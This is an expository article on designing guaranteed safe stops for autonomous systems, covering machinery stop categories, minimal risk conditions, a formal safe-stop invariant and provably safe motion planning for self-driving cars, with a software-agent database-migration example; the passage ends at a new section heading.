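# Guaranteed Safe Stops for Autonomous AI Agents

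## What it means to stop an agent safely

A safe stop brings an autonomous system from whatever it is doing into a state where it can remain without causing unacceptable harm. Engineers have long dealt with this problem in factory machinery, and more recently in self-driving cars. It now also arises for software built on language models that can send emails, change customer records and approve payments. Halting such a system at an arbitrary moment can itself cause damage. Designers therefore have to decide in advance which states the system may stop in and how it will reach them, and ensure that it can still do so throughout its operation.

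An *agent* is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. A self-driving car is an agent. A *software agent* is a language model plus the program, often called a harness, that runs its tool calls. A *tool call* is a request to an outside program, such as reading a file or sending a payment. The harness connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that the harness therefore determines which actions the agent can take.

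### A car and a database

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling along a motorway at 108 km/h when it hits a deer and loses the sensors that cover the neighbouring lanes. Cutting the power to every system at once would leave a two-tonne car moving at 30 metres per second with nothing steering it. Braking to a halt in the lane is better, but it leaves a stationary car in the path of fast traffic. Stopping on the hard shoulder would be better still, but the car may no longer be able to detect whether the way there is clear. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs five seconds and 75 metres to stop, and its computer has to keep running throughout to brake, steer and estimate what lies ahead.

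Suppose a software agent is moving 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. For each record, it makes a copy in the new database, deletes the original and e-mails the customer a link to the new account page. An operator notices that the agent is garbling postal addresses and kills the process after it has copied record 6,000 but before it has deleted the original. Now 5,999 customers are only in the new database, 4,000 are only in the old one, and one is in both. A website that reads from only one of the databases will fail to find thousands of customers. Stopping the agent also doesn't correct the garbled addresses or recall the e-mails it has already sent.

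Killing the process is not always this harmful. If the whole job had run as a single transaction in one database, the database would have undone the unfinished work automatically. But a transaction covers two separate databases only if someone has built it to span them, and no database transaction covers an e-mail. An opinion article in Gulf News makes the general point, about customer records, that halting further changes does not correct the changes already made.

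Unlike the copied records, the e-mails cannot be withdrawn once sent. An action's *commit point* is the moment after which the agent can no longer withdraw the action's outside effect. An action is *irreversible* if nobody can later remove its effect or adequately compensate for it. A captured payment has passed its commit point, but a prompt refund may adequately compensate for it. An e-mail that reveals one customer's address to another has also passed its commit point, and it is irreversible because no later message can make the recipient forget the address. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of pause and cancel functions in agent software, treats delivered e-mails and captured payments together because clicking "reject" afterwards cannot withdraw either.

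### Three outcomes under one word

People use "stop" for at least three outcomes, and a system can achieve one without the others.

*Ending the computation*, or "pulling the plug", means that the agent's process no longer runs. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to keep the ability to do this to AI agents. This may be enough for a program that only answers questions.

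*Preventing further effects* means that nothing the agent has started, or might still start, changes the outside world. Ending the computation does not ensure this, because a request may already be on its way. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting language models to tools, one program can send another a notice to cancel an earlier request, but the notice may arrive after the work is complete. The receiving program should stop processing, though it may ignore the notice if the request cannot be cancelled. An operator who sees "cancelled" on the screen therefore knows only that a notice was sent. To prevent effects reliably, a designer needs a *gate*, a program outside the agent that every tool call must pass before it takes effect, and *complete mediation*, the condition that no action can reach the world except through the gate.

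The car and the database both need to reach a *safe state*, a condition in which the system can remain without causing unacceptable harm. A *fallback* is a prepared course of action that leads to a safe state when normal operation can no longer be trusted. The car's fallback might be to brake along a path to the shoulder. The fallback for the database might be a script that uses a log of changes to restore every customer's records to the old database.

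These outcomes can conflict. Killing the agent's process may also kill the only program that tracks which records it has moved. A gate that blocks every tool call prevents repairs as well as damage. A plan for stopping has to exempt the fallback from whatever halts the agent, so somebody must identify the fallback's actions in advance.

### Stop categories in machinery

Machinery engineers have a vocabulary for part of this problem. The standard IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical equipment of machines, and its British edition, BSI's *BS EN 60204-1:2018* (2018), sorts stop functions by what happens to the power that drives the actuators, the motors and other parts that move:

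- Category 0 removes the power immediately. The standard's term for the result is an uncontrolled stop.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to rest under control, then removes it.
- Category 2 brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must belong to category 0 or category 1, and the choice depends on a risk assessment of the particular machine. BSI allows an exception where removing power would create an additional risk, as one might expect with a hoist that needs its motor to hold a load. In that case the machine stays powered after the controlled stop, a monitor watches that it remains at rest, and the power goes off if the monitor detects movement, provided that this creates no hazard either. Resetting the emergency stop must not restart the machine. (The European text has since gained an amendment, which the Estonian edition,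 EVS's *Safety of machinery* (2025), incorporates.)

The categories carry over to the database example with one important difference. Killing the process resembles category 0. Letting the agent finish or undo record 6,000 and then ending the process resembles category 1. A category 2 stop would halt the agent between records but leave its process running, with its connections open and its log in memory. But an immediate power cut is a weaker measure for software than for the machines that the standard covers. A factory press loses its crushing force when it loses power, whereas a software agent acts through other people's programs, such as the mail server and the payment service, which keep processing the requests they have already received.

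### Minimal risk condition and safe state

In automated driving, the corresponding term is the *minimal risk condition*. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. At Level 3 on J3016's scale of driving automation, which runs from 0 to 5, a person must be ready to take over and, if necessary, bring the car to this condition. At Levels 4 and 5, the driving system must be able to do so itself. J3016 allows anything from a stop in the current path of travel to a drive back to the depot, depending on the failure and the surroundings.

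A condition can reduce risk without being safe. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021), Stolte, Ackermann and their co-authors define a safe state as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk", which implies a threshold. A car's minimal risk condition is the state its safety mechanisms bring it to, and the risk there may be above that threshold. Stolte and colleagues found that one draft international standard equated "safe state" with "minimal risk condition", while a technical report from the same period distinguished them.

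In a commentary on J3016, the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) proposes separating the *attainable* condition, the best the driving system can manage now, from the *expected* condition, the one it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may be both, since no driver could do better. If the driving system has lost its sensors but the wheels, brakes and shoulder are all in order, stopping in the lane is the attainable condition and stopping on the shoulder is the expected one, so the driving system has failed. The center argues that without this distinction the definition of Level 4 becomes circular, because a system that can only stop in its lane would always reach its "minimal risk condition", which would mean whatever condition it reached.

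The Stanford Center for Internet and Society concedes a drawback, which is that somebody has to draw a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, and it is unclear on which side a brake actuator falls. Still, the argument against circularity seems right, and it applies equally to software. The migration is expected to end with exactly one correct record for every customer. An agent that keeps no log may be able to reach only a frozen, half-migrated database, and calling that state safe because the agent can reach it would make the word meaningless. The industry is still working on its terms. SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (December 2025) offered a separate taxonomy of the ways a driverless vehicle can be stopped.

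Anyone who applies these definitions to software agents also has to state which losses count as harm. Stolte and colleagues build on the automotive standard ISO 26262, where "harm" covers only injury to people and damage to their health, not damage to property or reputation. By that definition, almost nothing the migration agent does could be harmful.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational

A *fail-safe* system responds to a fault by giving up its function and moving to a safe state. A *fail-operational* system keeps providing its function at full performance despite the fault. Stolte and colleagues define these terms with two quantities for each combination of faults $f$. The first, operability $o(f)$, is 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its specified function, 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide that function, and −1 if it is not in a safe state. The second, available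 performance $p_a(f)$, is compared with the nominal performance $p_{nom}$ of a fault-free system. A system is fail-safe if $o(f)=0$, and fail-operational if $o(f)=1$ and $p_a(f)\ge p_{nom}$. If $o(f)=1$ but performance is below nominal, the system is *fail-degraded*, like a car engine in limp-home mode. If $o(f)=-1$, it is *fail-unsafe*.

The classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. In a car steered by two electric motors with no mechanical link, a motor that goes slack when it develops a fault is fail-safe. If the other motor can supply all the torque needed to steer, the steering as a whole is fail-operational.

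For a moving car, then, being fail-safe as a whole requires some parts to be fail-operational. In Safe Halt, one of the example designs that Stolte and colleagues work through, the normal driving software continually plans an emergency path as well as its ordinary route while it is healthy. If that software fails, a separate system follows the stored path, using its own obstacle detection to set the speed. The switch that chooses between the two must keep working through the fault. Similarly, the migration's log of changes and the script that reads it must still work after the agent has stopped running.

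### The safe-stop invariant

The *safe-stop invariant* is the requirement that, at every moment, a checked fallback to a safe state is available. To write it down, let $R$ be the set of states that the agent can reach in normal operation, $S$ the set of safe states and $H$ the set of harmful ones. Let $\pi$ stand for a fallback and $w$ for everything outside the agent's control, such as other drivers or network delays, drawn from a set $W$ of possibilities that the designer has allowed for. Write $\phi(t;x,\pi,w)$ for the state the system is in $t$ seconds after it starts fallback $\pi$ from state $x$. Then the invariant is

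$$\forall x\in R\;\;\exists \pi\;\;\forall w\in W\;\;\exists \tau\in[0,T]:\quad \phi(\tau;x,\pi,w)\in S\ \text{ and }\ \phi(t;x,\pi,w)\notin H\ \text{ for all } t\in[0,\tau].$$

This means that from every reachable state there is a fallback that reaches the safe set within time $T$ without passing through a harmful state, whatever the allowed surroundings do. The fallback comes before the surroundings in the formula, so a single fallback must work for everything they are allowed to do. It may react to sensor readings, but it cannot depend on knowing in advance what another driver will do.

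The states from which the fallback works in this sense form the *recoverable set*, and the invariant requires $R$ to lie inside it. The safe set should itself be an *invariant set*, meaning that once the system is inside, it can be kept there forever. Hovering, for example, does not keep a drone safe indefinitely, because its battery runs down.

The formula also requires only that a fallback exists, not that it is ready to use. A person or program must have found the fallback, checked it and stored it where the agent's own faults cannot destroy it. Detecting a fault also takes time. If the car needs one second to notice that its sensors have failed, it travels 30 metres before the fallback begins.

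Most of the work of maintaining the invariant happens during normal operation, before anything goes wrong. A car satisfies it by always driving slowly enough to stop within the visible stretch of road. The migration as described above violates it, because the agent deletes originals and sends e-mails as it goes. A safer design copies all 10,000 records, checks the copies, switches the website over, and only later sends the e-mails and deletes the originals. Until the switch, the fallback is simply to discard the new database. This design requires double the storage and adds a delay. An irreversible action does not necessarily violate the invariant, since a correct e-mail does no harm. But if the action's effect is harmful, the system is already in $H$, where no fallback can begin, so any check has to come before the commit point.

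### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide the requirements on a running system into *safety* properties, which require that something bad never happens, and *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Leslie Lamport introduced the distinction in 1977 for concurrent programs. A collision refutes the safety property "the car never collides" at a definite moment, and nothing that happens later can undo that. No finite observation can refute the liveness property "the car eventually reaches the shoulder", because the car might still get there later.

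A safe stop needs both safety and liveness. In the formula, "meets no harmful state" is the safety part and "reaches the safe set" is the liveness part. A car that creeps along the motorway forever, looking for a perfect gap, may never hit anything, but it has not stopped. One that swerves across two lanes of traffic reaches the shoulder quickly and may kill someone on the way. The deadline $T$ makes a liveness failure detectable. If the designer promises arrival within ten seconds, a tester can time the stop and see whether the promise was kept, which is a good reason to distrust any stop function without a time limit.

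The invariant does not guarantee that the agent will get any work done. For example, a car that never leaves the garage satisfies it. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), which proposes a ladder of fallbacks for robots, recommends that developers publish how often a robot uses its fallbacks alongside its collision rate, since a robot that is safe only because it stops constantly is useless.

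### What a guarantee is

In engineering and mathematics, a *guarantee* is a conclusion proved from stated assumptions. The first rung of the ladder in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* is a braking manoeuvre that the designers verify beforehand for every state in the robot's operating range. The paper describes the manoeuvre as always available "under Assumption 1", so its availability is guaranteed only when that assumption holds.

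If an assumption fails, the conclusion of a valid proof may be false. The car's 75-metre stopping distance assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the same car takes ten seconds and 150 metres to stop. Similarly, a proof that no payment leaves without passing the gate assumes complete mediation, so it no longer applies if an overlooked password lets the agent log in to the bank directly.

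A complete set of assumptions about faults is especially hard to produce. Stolte and colleagues note that calling a whole system fail-safe requires knowledge of every fault combination that can occur, because a single combination outside the analysis can invalidate the claim. Their Safe Halt example also assumes that the place where the car stops is safe, and they leave the proof of this to further research.

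## Proofs for vehicles: a checked way to stop at every moment

### States with no way out

A collision can become unavoidable well before it happens. In *Inevitable collision states* (2003), Fraichard and Asama introduced the term *inevitable collision state* for any state from which a robot eventually hits an obstacle, whatever trajectory it follows. LaValle's textbook on planning illustrates the idea in *The region of inevitable collision* with a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h towards a large wall two metres away. If it can brake at 6 m/s², it needs 64 metres to stop, so the collision became unavoidable long before the vehicle got this close. At 10 km/h it would need only 64 centimetres and could still stop before the wall.

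To write the definition down, let $x_u(t)$ be the state that a car reaches after $t$ seconds if it starts in $x$ and applies the controls $u$. Let $\mathrm{occ}$ give the patch of road that the car covers in a state, and let $B(t)$ be the space that obstacles cover at time $t$. Then $x$ is an inevitable collision state if

$$\forall u\;\;\exists t\ge 0:\quad \mathrm{occ}(x_u(t))\cap B(t)\neq\emptyset .$$

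The safe-stop invariant requires more than avoiding inevitable collision states, because the definition of those states takes the obstacles' movements $B(t)$ as given and doesn't require anyone to have found the escape. Fraichard, in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (2007), proposed three criteria for safe motion and found that every navigation scheme he examined violated at least one of them. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* reports that most methods of approximating the set of inevitable collision states are either overly conservative or give no proper guarantee. It adds that nobody can ensure safety forever in general, though its algorithm does so in two special cases.

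A lorry whose driver has fallen asleep can hit a car that has stopped perfectly. Any proof about traffic therefore has to either give a weaker guarantee than "no collisions" or assume something about the other drivers. Some roboticists guarantee only that the vehicle will be at rest when a collision happens, which they call passive safety. Matthias Althoff and his colleagues at the Technical University of Munich instead assumed that other road users move legally. Most of the proofs and tests below come from this group.

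### Planning against every legal future

Pek, Koschi and Althoff concluded in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (2019) that a self-driving car has to check its own plans while it drives, because there are too many possible situations to check its software in each one before sale. They estimated about $10^{82}$ situations with ten other road users, five lanes and only 20 possible values for each variable.

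Magdici and Althoff, in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), set out the basic scheme, which uses two forecasts of the same traffic. The first contains only the most likely movement of each vehicle, and the car plans a comfortable route around it. The second contains every movement the other vehicles might make, and the car plans an emergency manoeuvre around all of them. In the version that the Munich group later put on the road, one planning cycle runs as follows:

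1. The ordinary planner proposes an intended trajectory. It may be any program, including one based on machine learning, because nothing in the proof depends on its quality.
2. A prediction program computes, for each road user and each future moment, the set of all positions that this road user could legally occupy.
3. The computer works out how long the car can follow the intended trajectory and still have a way out. This time is the *time-to-react*.
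4. Starting from that point, the computer plans a *fail-safe trajectory*, which avoids all the predicted positions and ends in a state where the car can stay safe.
5. If steps 3 and 4 succeed, the car adopts the new plan, which consists of the safe part of the intended trajectory followed by the fail-safe trajectory. If they fail, it carries on with the last plan that passed.

Step 2, *set-based prediction*, uses reachability analysis. The program takes every state the other vehicle might be in now, given sensor error, and applies every acceleration and turn that the assumptions allow. The result is an over-approximation, meaning that it must include every position the vehicle can reach but may also include some it cannot.

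The sets grow quickly. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and can speed up or slow down by at most 8 m/s². Its position along the lane is uncertain by 4 metres either way after one second and by 36 metres after three, which blocks 72 metres of road. To keep the sets manageable, the Munich group takes further assumptions from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, for instance that vehicles do not reverse along a lane, change into a lane that runs the other way, or speed up while being overtaken.

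### Where the manoeuvre may end

The 2016 scheme had a gap at the end of the emergency manoeuvre. In their simulations, Magdici and Althoff predicted all the possible movements of the vehicle ahead for one second. But their car was travelling at 20 m/s and needed two seconds to stop, even at the maximum deceleration of 10 m/s². A plan could therefore pass the check and still leave the car in an inevitable collision state one second later.

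Pek and Althoff, in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (2018), closed this gap with a condition on where a trajectory may end. An *invariably safe set* $\mathcal S(t)$ contains the states at time $t$ from which the car can avoid collisions forever. It is a version of the invariant set that changes with time because the traffic moves. The definition is recursive, since a state is safe if a collision-free trajectory leads from it to another safe state. The recursion starts with a car standing still in its lane behind a vehicle that has also stopped. The construction then works backwards in small time steps, finding first the states from which the car can reach that standstill without a collision, then the states from which it can reach those, and so on.

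The proof starts from the assumption that a vehicle standing in a traffic lane is safe, because the law requires drivers behind it to keep their distance. That assumption is as much a legal judgement as a physical one. Someone who thinks a stop in a live motorway lane is unsafe, as the argument about minimal risk conditions suggested, can accept every step of the proof and still reject its conclusion for that case.

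Computing the whole of $\mathcal S(t)$ takes too long for a moving car, so Pek and Althoff compute a part of it that is simple to describe. A state belongs to this part if the car is far enough behind the vehicle in front to avoid it either by braking or by swerving into a free adjacent lane. This leaves out some safe states, so the car will sometimes react earlier than it needs to, but the computing time grows only in proportion to the number of other road users.

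### From one check to safety for all time

The prediction in each cycle covers only a few seconds, but an induction over planning cycles extends the result to the whole journey. Pek and Althoff sketch this induction in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (2021). Let $I_c$ be the safe part of the intended trajectory in cycle $c$, $F_c$ the fail-safe trajectory that follows it, and $V_c$ the two joined together. The claim is that the car is following a verified plan in every cycle.

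The car starts at a standstill. If the computer verifies $V_0$, the car may set off along it. Otherwise the car stays where it is, which is itself a fail-safe trajectory.

Now assume that the car is following a verified plan $V_k$ in cycle $k$. If the computer verifies $V_{k+1}$ in the next cycle, the car switches to it and is again following a verified plan. If not, the car keeps following $V_k$, including $F_k$ at its end. Either way the claim holds for cycle $k+1$, so by induction it holds for every cycle.

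In the second case, the computer's check of $V_k$ is still valid even though traffic has moved since. The check covered everything that other road users were allowed to do, which includes whatever they have done in the meantime. Because $F_k$ ends in an invariably safe set, the car also stays safe after it reaches the end of its plan.

Nowhere does the induction assume that the planner succeeds. A car whose planner never found a verifiable plan would simply remain parked.

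### When no new manoeuvre arrives in time

If the computer is still calculating at the deadline, this counts in the proof as a failure to verify a new plan. The car then continues with the old plan, as it does after any other failed check, so no separate emergency routine has to start. The proof also doesn't need a limit on how long the planner takes, which would be hard to establish for complicated software.

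Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s with a broken-down lorry 150 metres ahead. If it brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, it needs 81 metres to stop. It can therefore hold its speed for another 69 metres, which gives it a time-to-react of 2.3 seconds. A planner that runs ten times a second can make 23 attempts in that time to find a better option, such as a lane change. The car brakes as planned and stops behind the lorry only if all of them fail. The fail-safe trajectory branches off as late as possible, so passengers notice nothing until then. If the danger passes while the car is braking, the car can verify a new intended trajectory and drive on.

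The old plan must remain usable despite whatever prevented the new one. Pek and colleagues store it in redundant memory so that the car can follow it even if the computer that runs the safety checks fails. They argue that this makes a second safety computer unnecessary. However, something must still read the memory and operate the brakes and steering. The 2018 proof of invariably safe sets assumes redundant hardware instead of addressing hardware faults, and it leaves the correctness of the car's software to other work.

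Designers can also make failed searches rarer. The Munich planners split the motion into a part along the lane and a part across it, and turn each into a convex optimisation problem, which fast solvers can handle without getting stuck in a local optimum. The split can miss manoeuvres that combine hard braking with hard steering. *Using Reachable Sets for Trajectory Planning of Automated Vehicles*, by Manzinger, Pek and Althoff, combines the optimisation with reachability analysis to find manoeuvres even where the free space is small and awkwardly shaped.

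### How much room a car needs

The safe distance behind another vehicle is the simplest part of the method to calculate by hand. Suppose two cars travel in the same lane at 30 m/s. The one in front can brake at 8 m/s², and the follower at only 6 m/s² after a delay $\delta$. If the leader brakes as hard as it can, it stops after $30^2/(2\cdot 8)=56.25$ metres. The follower covers $30\,\delta$ metres before its brakes bite and another $30^2/(2\cdot 6)=75$ metres while braking. In the formula that Pek and Althoff use, with speeds $v$ and decelerations $a$, the required gap is

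$$\Delta=v_{\text{follower}}\,\delta+\frac{v_{\text{follower}}^2}{2a_{\text{follower}}}-\frac{v_{\text{leader}}^2}{2a_{\text{leader}}}=30\,\delta+18.75 .$$

The follower needs a gap of 24.75 metres if the delay is 0.2 seconds, and 48.75 metres if it is one second. The longer delay nearly doubles the gap, so a car with a slow computer has to stay much further back.

Comparing the two stopping points is enough here because the follower is never slower than the leader, so the gap is smallest at the end. The comparison can fail when the follower has the better brakes. Ignoring the delay, suppose the follower travels at 30 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the leader travels at 20 m/s and can brake at only 4 m/s². The stopping points differ by 6.25 metres, but the follower closes 12.5 metres by the time the two speeds are equal. A gap of 10 metres would therefore look sufficient, but the cars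 would crash while both were still moving. Pek and Althoff use a second formula for such cases.

The result holds only if the leader brakes no harder than assumed. If the leader brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 45 metres, and a follower that left a gap of 24.75 metres hits it at nearly 12 m/s, or about 42 km/h. If the leader runs into a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the follower needs a gap of the full 81 metres.

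Swerving can take less room than braking. Suppose the follower can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s² and must move 3.5 metres to enter the next lane. Including a 0.2-second steering delay, this takes about 1.5 seconds, during which the gap to the braking leader shrinks by about 9 metres. A gap of about 9 metres is therefore enough, if the next lane has room for the follower at a safe distance from other vehicles. The planner still tries braking first, on the grounds that passengers usually prefer it in an emergency, and swerves only when braking alone will not avoid the collision.

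### The rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known alternative is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. RSS defines safe distances along and across the lane, and a proper response, usually braking, when a distance becomes too short. Its rule for following another car has the same structure as the formula above but is more pessimistic about the follower, which may still be speeding up during its response time $\rho$:

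$$d=v_{\text{follower}}\,\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{acc}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_{\text{follower}}+\rho\, a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{follower}}}-\frac{v_{\text{leader}}^2}{2a_{\text{leader}}} .$$

Here $a_{\text{follower}}$ is the least braking the follower is guaranteed to apply, and $a_{\text{leader}}$ is the hardest braking to expect from the leader. If the follower might be accelerating at 2 m/s², the cars in the example need about 27 metres for a response time of 0.2 seconds and 60 metres for one second. With $a_{\text{acc}}=0$, the two rules give the same result.

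Pek and Althoff argue that RSS cannot give strong guarantees, because it assumes that other road users follow common-sense rules which they may break. They also argue that it lacks a formal specification against which a car could check its trajectories while driving. The second criticism reflects a real difference, since the Munich method checks a particular manoeuvre against the traffic around the car and keeps that manoeuvre ready. The first criticism also applies to their own proof, which assumes that other road users behave legally, so a driver who breaks the law can invalidate its guarantee.

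### Errors, disturbances and hidden road users

Measurement error is the easiest kind of uncertainty to handle. If the sensors locate a cyclist to within half a metre, the prediction starts from every position where the cyclist might be. This makes the predicted sets larger, so the car keeps further away. The method works only if the error bound is correct and the sensors have detected the cyclist. The 2021 proof assumes that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view.

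The car also strays from its own plan, because of wind, worn tyres or a mathematical model that simplifies how it steers. Pek and colleagues therefore compute a second family of sets, $O_{\text{ego}}(t)$, which contain every position the car itself might occupy while its controller tries to follow the plan. With $O_B(t)$ for all the positions that others might occupy, a plan with horizon $t_h$ passes if

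$$O_{\text{ego}}(t)\cap O_B(t)=\emptyset\quad\text{for all }t\in[0,t_h].$$

Pek and Althoff cover this in less detail for the version they tested on the road. They say that one can add a safety margin around obstacles or compute the car's own sets, but that neither is the focus of that work.

A safe stop is harder to guarantee when the car cannot see part of the road. The 2018 work on invariably safe sets places imaginary stationary obstacles at the edge of the sensors' view, so that the car can always stop within the road it can see. On a bend that hides everything beyond 50 metres, a car with the brakes and 0.2-second delay of the earlier example could travel at no more than about 23 m/s, or 84 km/h. Because something may also come out from behind the bend, *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) extends the prediction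 to moving road users that might be hidden, again using formalised traffic rules to limit the predicted movements.

When a road user breaks a rule, the program drops that rule for that road user. If a pedestrian steps out against a red light, for example, the program no longer assumes that this pedestrian will wait. This is often enough, because most violations begin while there is still room to react. But if a driver cuts in two metres ahead and brakes hard, the violation itself makes the crash unavoidable. The Munich group acknowledges this limit. Pek (2020), in *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, calls the property "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as the others act legally. If a collision happens anyway, the 2021 paper claims, the car's makers can show that somebody else broke the rules, which is more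 useful to them in court than it is to the passengers.

The physical limits in the prediction are also assumptions, and they are easy to overlook in a table of parameters. In the 2021 road tests, the prediction assumed that pedestrians never move faster than 2 m/s, but a running child can exceed that speed. It also capped the acceleration and braking of other vehicles at 5 m/s², whereas Pek and colleagues had used 8 m/s² in their simulations. A car braking from 13.9 m/s at the higher rate stops about 7 metres sooner than one braking at the lower rate. Anyone certifying such a system would have to justify these numbers at least as carefully as the induction.

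### The point of no return

Some manoeuvres depend more on other drivers' good behaviour at certain moments than at others. Suppose a car pulls out to overtake a lorry on a two-lane road, having checked that it has enough time if oncoming traffic keeps to the speed limit. For the first few seconds, it can still brake and drop back behind the lorry. Once it is alongside, it has no room to pull in behind the lorry and not yet enough in front. If an oncoming car is speeding, the earlier check no longer holds, and the overtaking car may have no safe option left.

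Pek, Koschi and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways*, divide such trajectories at two points. Up to the *point of no return*, the car can break off the manoeuvre and remain in an invariably safe set. From the *point of guaranteed arrival* onwards, it is in such a set again, here ahead of the lorry. They call the stretch between these points a safety-critical passageway. They can guarantee safety without a time limit outside the passageway, but inside it safety depends on the assumptions holding until the car is through. The car cannot remove this dependence, so their method makes the passageway as short as possible before the manoeuvre begins. A software agent passes a similar point of no return when it commits a payment, but it may never reach a point of guaranteed arrival.

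### Simulations and road tests

Magdici and Althoff tested the idea on recorded traffic from US Highway 101 in Los Angeles. In one run, a simulated car travelling at 20 m/s started 37 metres behind a recorded vehicle travelling at 13.5 m/s. After 4.5 seconds the recorded vehicle moved unexpectedly to the left. The simulated car crashed into it when the planner considered only the vehicle's most likely path, but avoided the collision when it had an emergency manoeuvre in reserve. In another run with two vehicles ahead, the simulated car used an emergency manoeuvre to avoid the first. The second later began to change lanes but broke off after one time step, and the simulated car continued along its planned route. The demonstration covered only a few scenes, the recorded drivers could not react to the simulated car, and the paper gives no computing times.

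Later work supplied the times and a real car. Each row below describes a single scenario, and the computing time covers one complete check.

| Scenario | Setting | Car's speed | Result | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle cuts in on a motorway | Simulation | 23 m/s | Swerves to the hard shoulder | 16 ms | Pek and colleagues |
| Pedestrian crosses on red | Simulation | 13.8 m/s | Avoids the pedestrian | 14 ms | Pek and colleagues |
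| Stationary dummy car in the lane | BMW test car | about 10 m/s | Brakes to a halt | 13 ms | Pek and Althoff |
| Simulated vehicle cuts in and brakes | BMW test car | 12.6 m/s | Swerves to the shoulder | 26 ms | Pek and Althoff |
| Pedestrian steps into the lane | BMW test car | 12.2 m/s | Swerves to the next lane, then stops | 23 ms | Pek and Althoff |

The test with the dummy car is the most telling, because Pek and Althoff replaced the ordinary planner with a malicious one that chose random speeds, weaved randomly from side to side and ignored the foam car in its lane. The safety layer let the BMW follow these instructions for seven seconds, then braked it to a stop directly in front of the foam car. This is good evidence that the planner need not be trustworthy. The same combination of an untrusted planner and a trustworthy fallback works well beyond cars, as long as someone can build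 the fallback.

The car stayed safe in all 127 driving experiments. However, the other vehicle in the cut-in test existed only in the car's computer, and the pedestrian was a foam figure at the roadside whose movements the computer simulated, so the experiments mostly did not test how well the car perceives real, unpredictable people. Also, 127 successes are too few to establish a very low failure rate. Even if the experiments had been a random sample of dangerous situations, which they were not, they would be compatible at the usual 95 per cent confidence level with a failure in about one situation in 43. The case for the method rests on the proof, and the experiments mainly show that its mathematical model of the car is close enough to a real BMW and that the computer is fast enough.

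The evidence that the planner is fast enough is good but incomplete. Pek and Althoff want it to be able to replan 20 times a second, or once every 50 milliseconds. In dense traffic, their prediction took 20.1 milliseconds on average and the fail-safe planner took 16.1. These averages don't rule out an occasional late result, but if that happens, the car just keeps its old plan.

### The cost of assuming the worst

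Critics of worst-case prediction object that a car that prepares for everything will hardly move. In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues argue that a robot in a crowd has to stop and wait too often because so many states count as inevitable collision states. They propose estimating the probability of a collision in each state and letting the robot proceed when it is low enough. This gets the robot through the crowd, but someone has to decide what probability of collision is acceptable.

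The Munich group replies that their car only has to prove that the first part of its intended trajectory and the stopping manoeuvre are safe, rather than the whole trajectory, so the predicted sets have less time to grow. They also limit the prediction to legal behaviour, which keeps oncoming cars in their own lane. Otherwise the predicted set for every oncoming vehicle on a country road would block the car's path.

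To see whether this is enough, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives through ordinary afternoon traffic on a 17-kilometre route near Munich, with a human at the wheel. They then ran the safety layer on the recordings to see when it would have intervened. They report results for the drive with the most interventions, in which the system failed to verify the driver's current course in 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64 per cent). If the checks were evenly spaced, those failures cover about 23 seconds of a roughly 23-minute drive.

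They then examined all 101 cases by hand and judged 47 of the interventions justified. In 26 of these the driver was too close to the vehicle in front, in 18 the car's picture of its surroundings was too uncertain, and in three a pedestrian had suddenly entered the road. The other 54 were false alarms. Fourteen occurred because the solver failed to find a manoeuvre that existed, and seven because a vehicle left the mapped area to park. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 per cent.

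These figures are enough to answer the objection for moderately busy roads, but they are weaker evidence for a crowded market street. The safety layer also never took control on these drives, so nobody knows how the drivers behind would have reacted to the extra braking. Pek also reports user studies with an adaptive cruise control system in which the safety layer seemed to make passengers feel safer and more comfortable.

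The remaining 33 false alarms all occurred because the prediction didn't yet include right-of-way rules, so it included oncoming vehicles turning across the car's path even when they were required to wait. Adding those rules would remove the largest source of needless braking, but the car would no longer prepare for a driver who turns without looking, at least until that driver had visibly begun to turn. Every rule added to the prediction lets the car drive more normally, but it also means the car no longer prevents some accidents for which someone else is to blame.

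A safety proof could cover the actions a careful driver would expect from others, rather than those the law permits. In *The Field of Safe Motion*, published by the robotaxi company Waymo, Johnson, Engström and Victor propose a model that determines whether a driver has a collision-free way out at any given moment, given the driver's physical abilities and the foreseeable actions of others. Turning without looking, for example, is illegal but foreseeable. Including such actions would give more protection than legal safety does, but the designer would have to decide which kinds of bad driving are foreseeable, and the traffic code doesn't list them.

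## Proofs for unverified controllers: switching to a trusted fallback

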